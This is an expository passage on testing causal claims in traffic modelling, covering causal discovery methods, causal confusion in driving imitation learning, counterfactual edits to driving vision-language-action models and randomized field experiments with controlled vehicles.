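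This change is evidence of causation if we assume that interventions can alter existing causal arrows but not create new ones, and that the hidden cause contributes the same amount everywhere. The second assumption could easily fail in traffic. If the signals at the roadworks have a variance of 4 in the fifth town instead of 1, the weight from X to Y rises there from 0.8 to 0.94, and this change of 0.14 is enough for the method to produce a causal arrow that doesn't exist.

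In simulations with five recorded series and one hidden cause, GRACE ranked every true arrow above every false one, while linear Granger causality ranked them correctly 67% of the time. The researchers also tested GRACE on German river data, after removing an upstream station from the data to create a hidden common cause. GRACE scored 90%, compared with 86% for the next best method. The researchers describe the river conditions as only resembling interventions, because nobody had deliberately changed a known part of the river system.

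Other simulations show where the method stops working. Zhang and colleagues reduced an arrow's weight from 0.5 to 0.05 in some of five environments. The shared weight they recovered was 0.49 with one altered environment, 0.36 with two and 0.07 with three, a majority of the five. They also measured how much each estimated weight varied between environments. The altered arrow scored 0.263, well above a noise level of 0.127, but a true arrow that no intervention had changed scored 0.057, in the same range as the false ones. Low variation is therefore no evidence that an arrow is false.

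The method was also much less accurate when the recorded series had a strong effect on the hidden one. This matters for traffic because a pedestrian hidden from the cameras may react to the same cars that react to the pedestrian.

Driving datasets cover several cities and countries, and researchers can split recordings by weather or time of day, but most of these differences affect the hidden causes too. Rain, for example, changes how closely people follow, but also what they can see and how often there is a hazard ahead. A change aimed at one response might be more useful, such as a software update that makes one manufacturer's cars keep a longer gap. If researchers knew which cars had the update, they could compare how those cars follow others before and after it, on the same roads. Public trajectory datasets don't generally identify such changes, so most of their variation is probably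 unsuitable for this method.

### Causal confusion and the brake light

Passive recordings can also mislead a program that learns to drive by imitation, and researchers have used interventions to correct the mistake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns from camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings almost perfectly, but on the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is off. An otherwise identical program that can't see the dashboard learns to respond to the pedestrian.

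They found the same symptom in results that Dequan Wang and co-workers had published for a simulated driving task in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One program received the car's past path and the other did not:

| Measure | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
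| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The program with more information predicted the human driver better and drove worse.

To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to imitate the expert using any subset of the input variables, by switching variables on and off at random during training. Each of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ variables represents a different guess about what causes the expert's actions. They then compared the policies learned for these subsets in one of two ways.

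One intervention was to let the policies act and add up each one's reward. In the dashboard example, a policy that relies on the brake light would soon hit something. The other was to show an expert the situations where the policies disagreed most and ask what to do. With the brake light on and an empty road ahead, the expert would keep driving, which rules out the light as a cause of braking.

On two simple simulated control tasks, the method identified the correct causes within tens of attempts by letting the policies act. Asking an expert also worked, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks an expert about situations the learner encounters. On three Atari games, letting the policies act improved the scores, but asking an expert didn't help. De Haan and colleagues didn't test their solution on driving. It worked less well when the input variables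 mixed causes with irrelevant information, as the pixels of a camera image do.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal diagnosis. If the recordings contain everything that affects the expert's action, they argue, then

$$P(a_t \mid do(s_t)) = P(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ is the action. Given unlimited data covering every situation, and a sufficiently flexible model, ordinary imitation would learn the right response. They blame feedback instead. A program that has learned to repeat its last action brakes once by mistake, sees that it was braking, and goes on braking. This takes it into situations that the expert never encountered, where it makes more mistakes. Over $T$ steps with an error rate of $\epsilon$, the total cost can grow as $T^2\epsilon$ instead of $T\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate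 of 0.001, that is a worst case of 10 instead of 0.1.

Both sides expect a program's accuracy on recordings to poorly predict how it will drive. Spencer and colleagues also accept that imitation can fail even with unlimited data when there is a hidden common cause. Their remedy uses a simulator to find out which situations the learner gets into, and reuses the existing recordings instead of asking the expert again.

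Researchers have since found less demanding remedies for particular cases. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with programs that copy their own previous action. Because the misleading variable is known in advance, its method needs no interaction with the environment during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary only the state in which each demonstration starts. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a true cause of the expert's actions, and they illustrate the method on two simple control tasks.

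The problem persists in recent driving systems. Systems that do well on recorded driving often get much worse when they control the vehicle, which *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes to causal confusion. The paper's remedy outperformed earlier systems on Bench2Drive, a test in simulated traffic, with an average success rate of 48.64%. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) observes that each form of the problem has so far needed either its own fix or expensive queries to an expert, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one form works on another.

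These experiments establish what causes the actions of the driver being imitated. In a graph of a traffic scene, they test only the arrows pointing to the recording vehicle. The vehicle could test arrows in the other direction by slightly varying its speed at random moments and measuring how the cars behind respond. Because the timing would be random, no hidden hazard could explain a consistent response. Testing an arrow between two other road users would require control over one of them, which the vehicle doesn't have.

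## Checking causal claims against known effects

A recording contains only one version of each scene, but an experimenter can rerun a simulated scene without one of the road users and measure whose path changes. The experimenter can then check a forecasting model against these known effects. Simulated road users only behave as programmed, though, so finding out how real drivers respond requires experiments with people.

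### Crowds with programmed influences

Rahimi and colleagues simulated scenes with ORCA, a program that moves pedestrians towards their goals while avoiding collisions. Each scene had between 8 and 18 agents, including the target. The researchers removed the others one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the target's path. They called an agent non-causal if its effect was below 0.02 and causal if it was above 0.1. A causal agent was direct if the target could see it at some point, and indirect if the target never saw it.

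They then trained six forecasting models on these scenes, deleted agents from the input, and compared the change in each forecast with the true effect:

$$\text{causal error} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big\lvert\hat{\mathcal{E}}_i - \mathcal{E}_i\big\rvert$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal{E}}_i$ is how far the forecast moves when agent $i$ disappears, $\mathcal{E}_i$ is how far the target's simulated path moves, and $K$ is the number of agents. The six models' errors ranged from 0.024 to 0.049 for non-causal agents, from 0.330 to 0.723 for direct causes and from 0.354 to 0.724 for indirect ones. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that recent models already handle irrelevant agents fairly well, and that their main weakness is underestimating real influence, especially when it is indirect.

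As in the deletion tests, a model that ignored all other agents would do well on the non-causal ones. It would estimate every effect as zero, so its error would be below 0.02, lower than that of any of the six models. Among the six, the model with the largest error for non-causal agents had the smallest errors for both kinds of causal agent. The most accurate forecaster had the largest errors for causal agents, so forecasting accuracy was also a poor guide to how well a model estimated causal effects.

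The simulated crowds also contain few irrelevant agents. An average scene has 13 agents, of which about 8 are direct causes and only 1.3 are non-causal, whereas human labellers marked 13% of the agents in Waymo scenes as causal. Removal effects measure the size of a change but not its direction, so a model could get a perfect score by predicting that the target would speed up when it actually slowed down by the same amount.

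Rahimi and colleagues also used the known effects in training. A forecasting model encodes each scene as a list of numbers, and removing an agent with a small effect should change this encoding less than removing one with a large effect. If agent $i$ has a smaller effect than agent $j$, and removing them changes the encoding by $d_i$ and $d_j$, the ranking loss is

$$\max(0,\; d_i - d_j + m)$$

where $m$ is a small margin, 0.001 in their experiments. If $d_i = 0.05$ and $d_j = 0.03$, the order is wrong and the loss is 0.021. Once $d_j$ exceeds $d_i$ by at least the margin, the loss is zero. With this loss, the forecasting model AutoBots estimated causal effects more accurately. It also made better forecasts in denser crowds and in a narrow street, neither of which it had seen in training.

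In another experiment, AutoBots learned to forecast real pedestrians from the ETH-UCY recordings while the ranking loss applied only to simulated scenes. The table gives its average error in metres, next to a version that simply learned to forecast the simulated scenes as well:

| Share of real recordings used | Real recordings only | Plus simulated scenes | Plus ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.516 |
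| 50% | 0.525 | 0.523 | 0.499 |
| 100% | 0.517 | 0.507 | 0.494 |

The model did about as well when trained with the ranking loss on a quarter of the recordings as when trained without it on all of them. On basketball recordings, the ranking loss reduced the error from 0.562 to 0.544 metres.

Nobody knows the true effects in either set of recordings, so these results show that the forecasts improved but not that the estimates of who influenced whom did. ORCA is also a poor model of the people in ETH-UCY, since its own forecasts of their paths had an average error of 1.28 metres. The ranking loss may therefore have taught AutoBots something general, such as to give more weight to people in the target's way. Training with the simulated effects shuffled among the agents would show whether the improvement depends on matching each effect to the right agent.

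A simulator can't establish how real drivers behave, because its designers chose the simulated behavior in advance. For example, the pedestrians in these crowds have a 210-degree field of view, so they don't react to a person directly behind them, whereas drivers can see behind them in their mirrors. Training simulated drivers on recordings doesn't solve this problem. In the earlier roadworks example, a simulator trained on the two cars' paths could make car Y respond to car X, although both drivers were responding to a worker.

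Simulation is a better way to test a method for learning graphs. Researchers could program the roadworks scene with the worker in it, leave the worker out of the data, and check whether CRiTIC draws the false arrow. A method that fails when the influences are simple and known is unlikely to do better with real drivers.

### Editing what a driving model sees

Vision-language-action models take camera images, write a short text about the scene, and output a path for the vehicle. The text often contains a causal claim, for example that the vehicle is slowing for a pedestrian. In 2026, several groups tested such claims by changing the models' input.

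In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to erase one object at a time from front-camera images of 210 nuScenes scenes and fill the gap with plausible background. This gave them 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. They ran the model Alpamayo 1 on both images in each pair and measured how far its average predicted path moved. Erasing a bus moved the path by 0.66 metres on average, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. The shift was larger for red lights (0.76 metres) than for green ones (0.23 metres).

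These averages are plausible, but the results for individual objects were unstable. When the researchers reran the model with different random seeds, only 39.7% of the three most influential objects in a scene stayed in the top three. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. Much of the measured shift may be random variation between runs, which the researchers could estimate by running the model repeatedly on the unedited image. Erasing an object brought the model's best path closer to the true one in 49.3% of cases, so the model's use of an object was about as likely to hurt its forecast as to help.

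Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the text as well as the images. They changed the meaning of the reasoning that each of four models had written, then had the model produce a new path from the altered text. A model might react to any change in wording, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

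The largest effect was in Alpamayo-1.5. Rewriting its decision, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right", moved the path 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did. That difference was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. In ORION, the same kind of edit had no more effect than a paraphrase. AutoVLA reacted more when its text was missing than when the text recommended a different manoeuvre.

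They also erased the object that a model's text had given as the reason. The new text never mentioned the missing object, but the new path didn't always match the manoeuvre described in the text. Even without any editing, Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side stated in its text in only 71 of 155 cases, compared with 187 of 202 for AutoVLA on another dataset. This count may slightly understate how often Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its text, because a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right can still end on the right. But its paths ended in almost the same place on average whether the text described a move to the left or right, so the text was a poor predictor of where the vehicle would go.

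*CausalDriveBench* describes changes to the scene in words instead of editing the images. For example, a question might be whether the vehicle would still have proceeded if the light had been red, when the images show a green one. The benchmark has 7,285 questions and 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, where random guessing would score 45.8%, and four did worse than chance. UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate paths in ordinary scenes, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but its average error was 2.90 metres when a question described an intervention. It answered 54.9% of the questions correctly.

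Across the 13 models, the correlation between path error and correct answers was −0.1, which the paper interprets as a separation between language and planning. Thirteen models are too few to establish that, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5 and a fairly strong relation could exist. The reference paths also came from language models and planning software rather than from recorded driving, though automatic checks removed those that hit something or left the road.

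Editing tests can show that a model's output depends on the wrong object, or that its stated reason had little to do with its path. But they can't show how people on the road influence each other, because erasing a pedestrian from an image or deleting an agent from a forecasting model's input doesn't undo how drivers have already reacted.

### Experiments with a controlled vehicle

An experimenter can test how drivers respond to a car by controlling that car. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022) lists field experiments in which a lead car followed a speed profile fixed in advance. This is close to a literal $do(X = x)$, because nothing behind the lead car could alter its speed. In one of these experiments, Milanés and Shladover used four following cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead. The followers responded with a long delay and amplified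 the leader's changes in speed. This is clear evidence that the lead car influenced the cruise-control software, but it doesn't show how a lead car influences human drivers.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested human drivers on a circular track 260 metres long. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead and close any gap. With 21 cars on the track, waves of stopping and starting soon appeared without any outside cause. The experimenters then had one car hold a steady target speed whenever it was safe to do so. In their first experiment, the standard deviation of all the cars' speeds changed as follows:

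| Controlled car | Standard deviation of speeds (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Human control, wave present | 3.31 |
| Target speed 6.5 m/s | 1.69 |
| Target speed 7.0 m/s | 0.67 |
| Target speed 7.5 m/s | 0.64 |
| Target speed 8.0 m/s | 1.56 |
| Target speed 7.5 m/s again | 1.14 |
| Human control again | 1.44 |

The wave faded under control and came back when the experimenters set the target speed too high and again when they switched the control off. In a second experiment, a trained driver smoothed the traffic by hand, and the standard deviation fell from 2.36 to 1.19, then rose to 2.25 when the driver stopped. Coincidence could explain one of these changes but is unlikely to explain the whole sequence. However, the timing wasn't random, since the experimenters always waited for a wave before they took control. The result is also a total effect on the ring, so it doesn't show which drivers responded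 to which cars.

Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, tested the idea on a four-lane motorway near Nashville during the morning rush hour. One automated car drove steadily through a stop-and-go wave while 276 roadside cameras tracked all the vehicles around it. The variance of speeds was 19.6 m²/s² among the cars up to 1,400 metres ahead and 9.4 m²/s² among those up to 400 metres behind, which is 52% lower. In a lane without an automated car, the wave continued through the same stretch. The effect weakened beyond about 600 metres, and the variance among all the cars up to 1,400 metres behind was slightly higher than among those ahead.

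This is promising evidence from real traffic, but it comes from a single wave. The cars ahead and behind were in different parts of that wave, and lanes can differ for many reasons. Repeating the drive many times, choosing at random each time whether to smooth the traffic, would remove these doubts.

Driving simulators, in which a real person drives among programmed traffic, allow much more control. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) analysed 50 drivers who met an automated car at a junction. The car always yielded, never yielded, or yielded depending on what the driver did. By the paper's counts, the driver went first in 151 of 199 encounters with the car that always yielded, 116 of 200 with the responsive one and 10 of 195 with the one that never yielded.

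Part of this difference is mechanical, because a car that never yields will usually go first whatever the human does. The drivers' use of the pedals is more informative. At one junction, in encounters where the automated car went first, drivers braked as the yielding and responsive cars came near but accelerated behind the one that never yielded, apparently expecting it to clear the junction quickly. However, the analysis compares only encounters in which the same side went first, and who goes first depends on both the human and the automated car. People who let a yielding car go ahead of them may be unusually cautious, so some of the difference in pedal use could come from differences between the drivers themselves.

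In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) randomised the order in which 63 people drove through traffic with different shares of automated trucks. As the share rose from 20% to 80%, the proportion of following time that drivers spent at gaps shorter than 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. Their gaps behind trucks and behind cars hardly changed, which does not suggest that the trucks made them more careful. They kept longer gaps behind trucks throughout, and the proportion of following time they spent behind one rose from 8% to 48%. An intervention can therefore change average behaviour by changing who follows whom, even if nobody responds differently to a given vehicle.

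Simulator results may not carry over exactly to the road. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulator drivers braked less and responded more slowly than drivers in real traffic. Headsets like the one they used also tend to make distances look about a quarter shorter.

Drivers can respond to what they believe about a vehicle as well as to how it moves. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) describes a field experiment by Soni and colleagues in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when the other vehicle was automated. The experimenters attributed this to people exploiting the automated vehicle's defensive driving. Results from an experiment with a visibly automated car may therefore be wrong for an ordinary car making the same movements.

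### A test of a learned graph

None of these experiments tested a learned graph, but an experiment could do so by combining random timing with cameras that track every vehicle. *I-24 MOTION* (2023) describes a camera-equipped motorway near Nashville as a testbed for experiments in live traffic. If an automated vehicle, V, drove there and a model such as CRiTIC inferred a graph of the vehicles around it, the experiment could test whether the vehicles with an arrow from V actually respond to V.

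The researchers would first fix the trained model and the threshold for keeping an arrow. If they chose the threshold after seeing the results, they could pick whichever graph happened to fit. They would also specify the intervention exactly, for example that V slows by 1 metre per second over two seconds without showing its brake lights. In ordinary driving, V usually slows for a reason that other drivers can also see.

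Whenever the road was suitable, the model would infer its graph from the preceding second, and a random draw would then decide whether V slowed or kept its speed. Cameras would record each surrounding vehicle's change in speed over the next few seconds. For a group of vehicles, such as all those with an arrow from V, the estimated effect is

$$\hat{\tau} = \bar{y}_{\text{slowed}} - \bar{y}_{\text{kept}}$$

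where $\bar{y}$ is the average change in speed after each outcome of the draw. Because the draw is random, an unseen hazard couldn't produce a consistent difference. If the graph is right, vehicles with an arrow should slow down and vehicles without one should not.

The researchers would also have to decide how soon a response must come to count, because a car with no arrow from V may still slow down later in response to a car between them. Measuring both early and late would help separate direct responses from those that other drivers passed on.

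A correct result may not show that the graph is better than a simpler method, because the car right behind V nearly always responds to V, and any sensible method would draw an arrow to it. The test should therefore compare the graph with two simpler lists, one of the vehicles nearest to V and one of the vehicles whose forecasts improve most when the model receives V's past. Each list should contain as many vehicles as the graph has arrows from V.

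The comparison depends on the vehicles on which the lists disagree. Take a car in the next lane, level with V's rear bumper. It is close to V, and its speed rises and falls with V's because both are in the same congested traffic, so it would probably be on both simpler lists, the one based on proximity and the one based on prediction. If the graph has no arrow to it, the graph is right if the car doesn't react when V slows at random, and the simpler lists are right if it does. If the graph does no better overall than the predictive list, its arrows may still be causal, but calling the graph causal adds nothing to what prediction alone would have found.

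The number of trials needed depends on how much speeds vary anyway. If changes in speed have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 metre per second, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an average response $\delta$ of 0.2 metres per second at the usual 5% significance level, each outcome of the draw needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = 392$$

trials. If the lists disagree in a useful way at one suitable moment in ten, that makes about 7,800 moments in all, or 130 hours of driving at one a minute. Showing that a missing arrow is correct takes more. If the true average response is zero, an 80% chance of establishing that it lies within 0.05 metres per second of zero requires about 6,900 trials for each outcome. That is a lot for one car but not for a fleet.

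The test measures averages, so it can't confirm an arrow in any single scene, and opposite responses could cancel out. Comparing the spread of the responses as well as their averages would help detect such cancellation.

### Safety, and arrows between other drivers

An experimenter can make a car ease off slightly in live traffic, but can't make it brake hard at random. The responses that matter most for avoiding crashes are therefore the hardest to test. A driver who ignores a small change in speed may also react strongly to a large one. Test tracks and driving simulators can cover some of these cases. Stern and colleagues told their drivers to steer off the ring if anything went wrong, and kept the controlled car half a car's width further out than the others to make emergency manoeuvres easier. Simulator participants can also consent, as those in Chen and colleagues' study did, but other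 motorists on a public road cannot.

Safety measures can also bias the results. Hayat and colleagues gave their car a safety module that could override its target speed. If such a module cancelled some of V's slowdowns because the car behind was too close, the remaining slowdowns would have happened in easier conditions than the trials in which V kept its speed. The researchers can prevent this by checking safety before the random draw and by counting each trial according to the draw, even if the module later intervened.

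Arrows between two other drivers are harder to test because the experimenters control neither. They could hire someone to drive one of the cars, but that person might not drive like the one in the recording. In a driving simulator, they can control any of the programmed cars and measure how the participant responds to each one, but they still can't set one real driver's behaviour to see how it affects another.

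V's random slowdowns can be used to do this indirectly. Suppose car B follows V and car C follows B. If V slows by 1 metre per second, and this makes B slow by 0.8 and C by 0.4 on average, then B's effect on C is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Statisticians call V's slowdown an instrumental variable. The calculation is valid only if V affects C through B alone. If C's driver can see V over the roof of B and slows by a further 0.1 as a result, C slows by 0.5 and the estimate becomes 0.625, although B's real effect hasn't changed. The method might work when B is a lorry that blocks the view, but it would probably fail at an open junction, where all the drivers can see each other.
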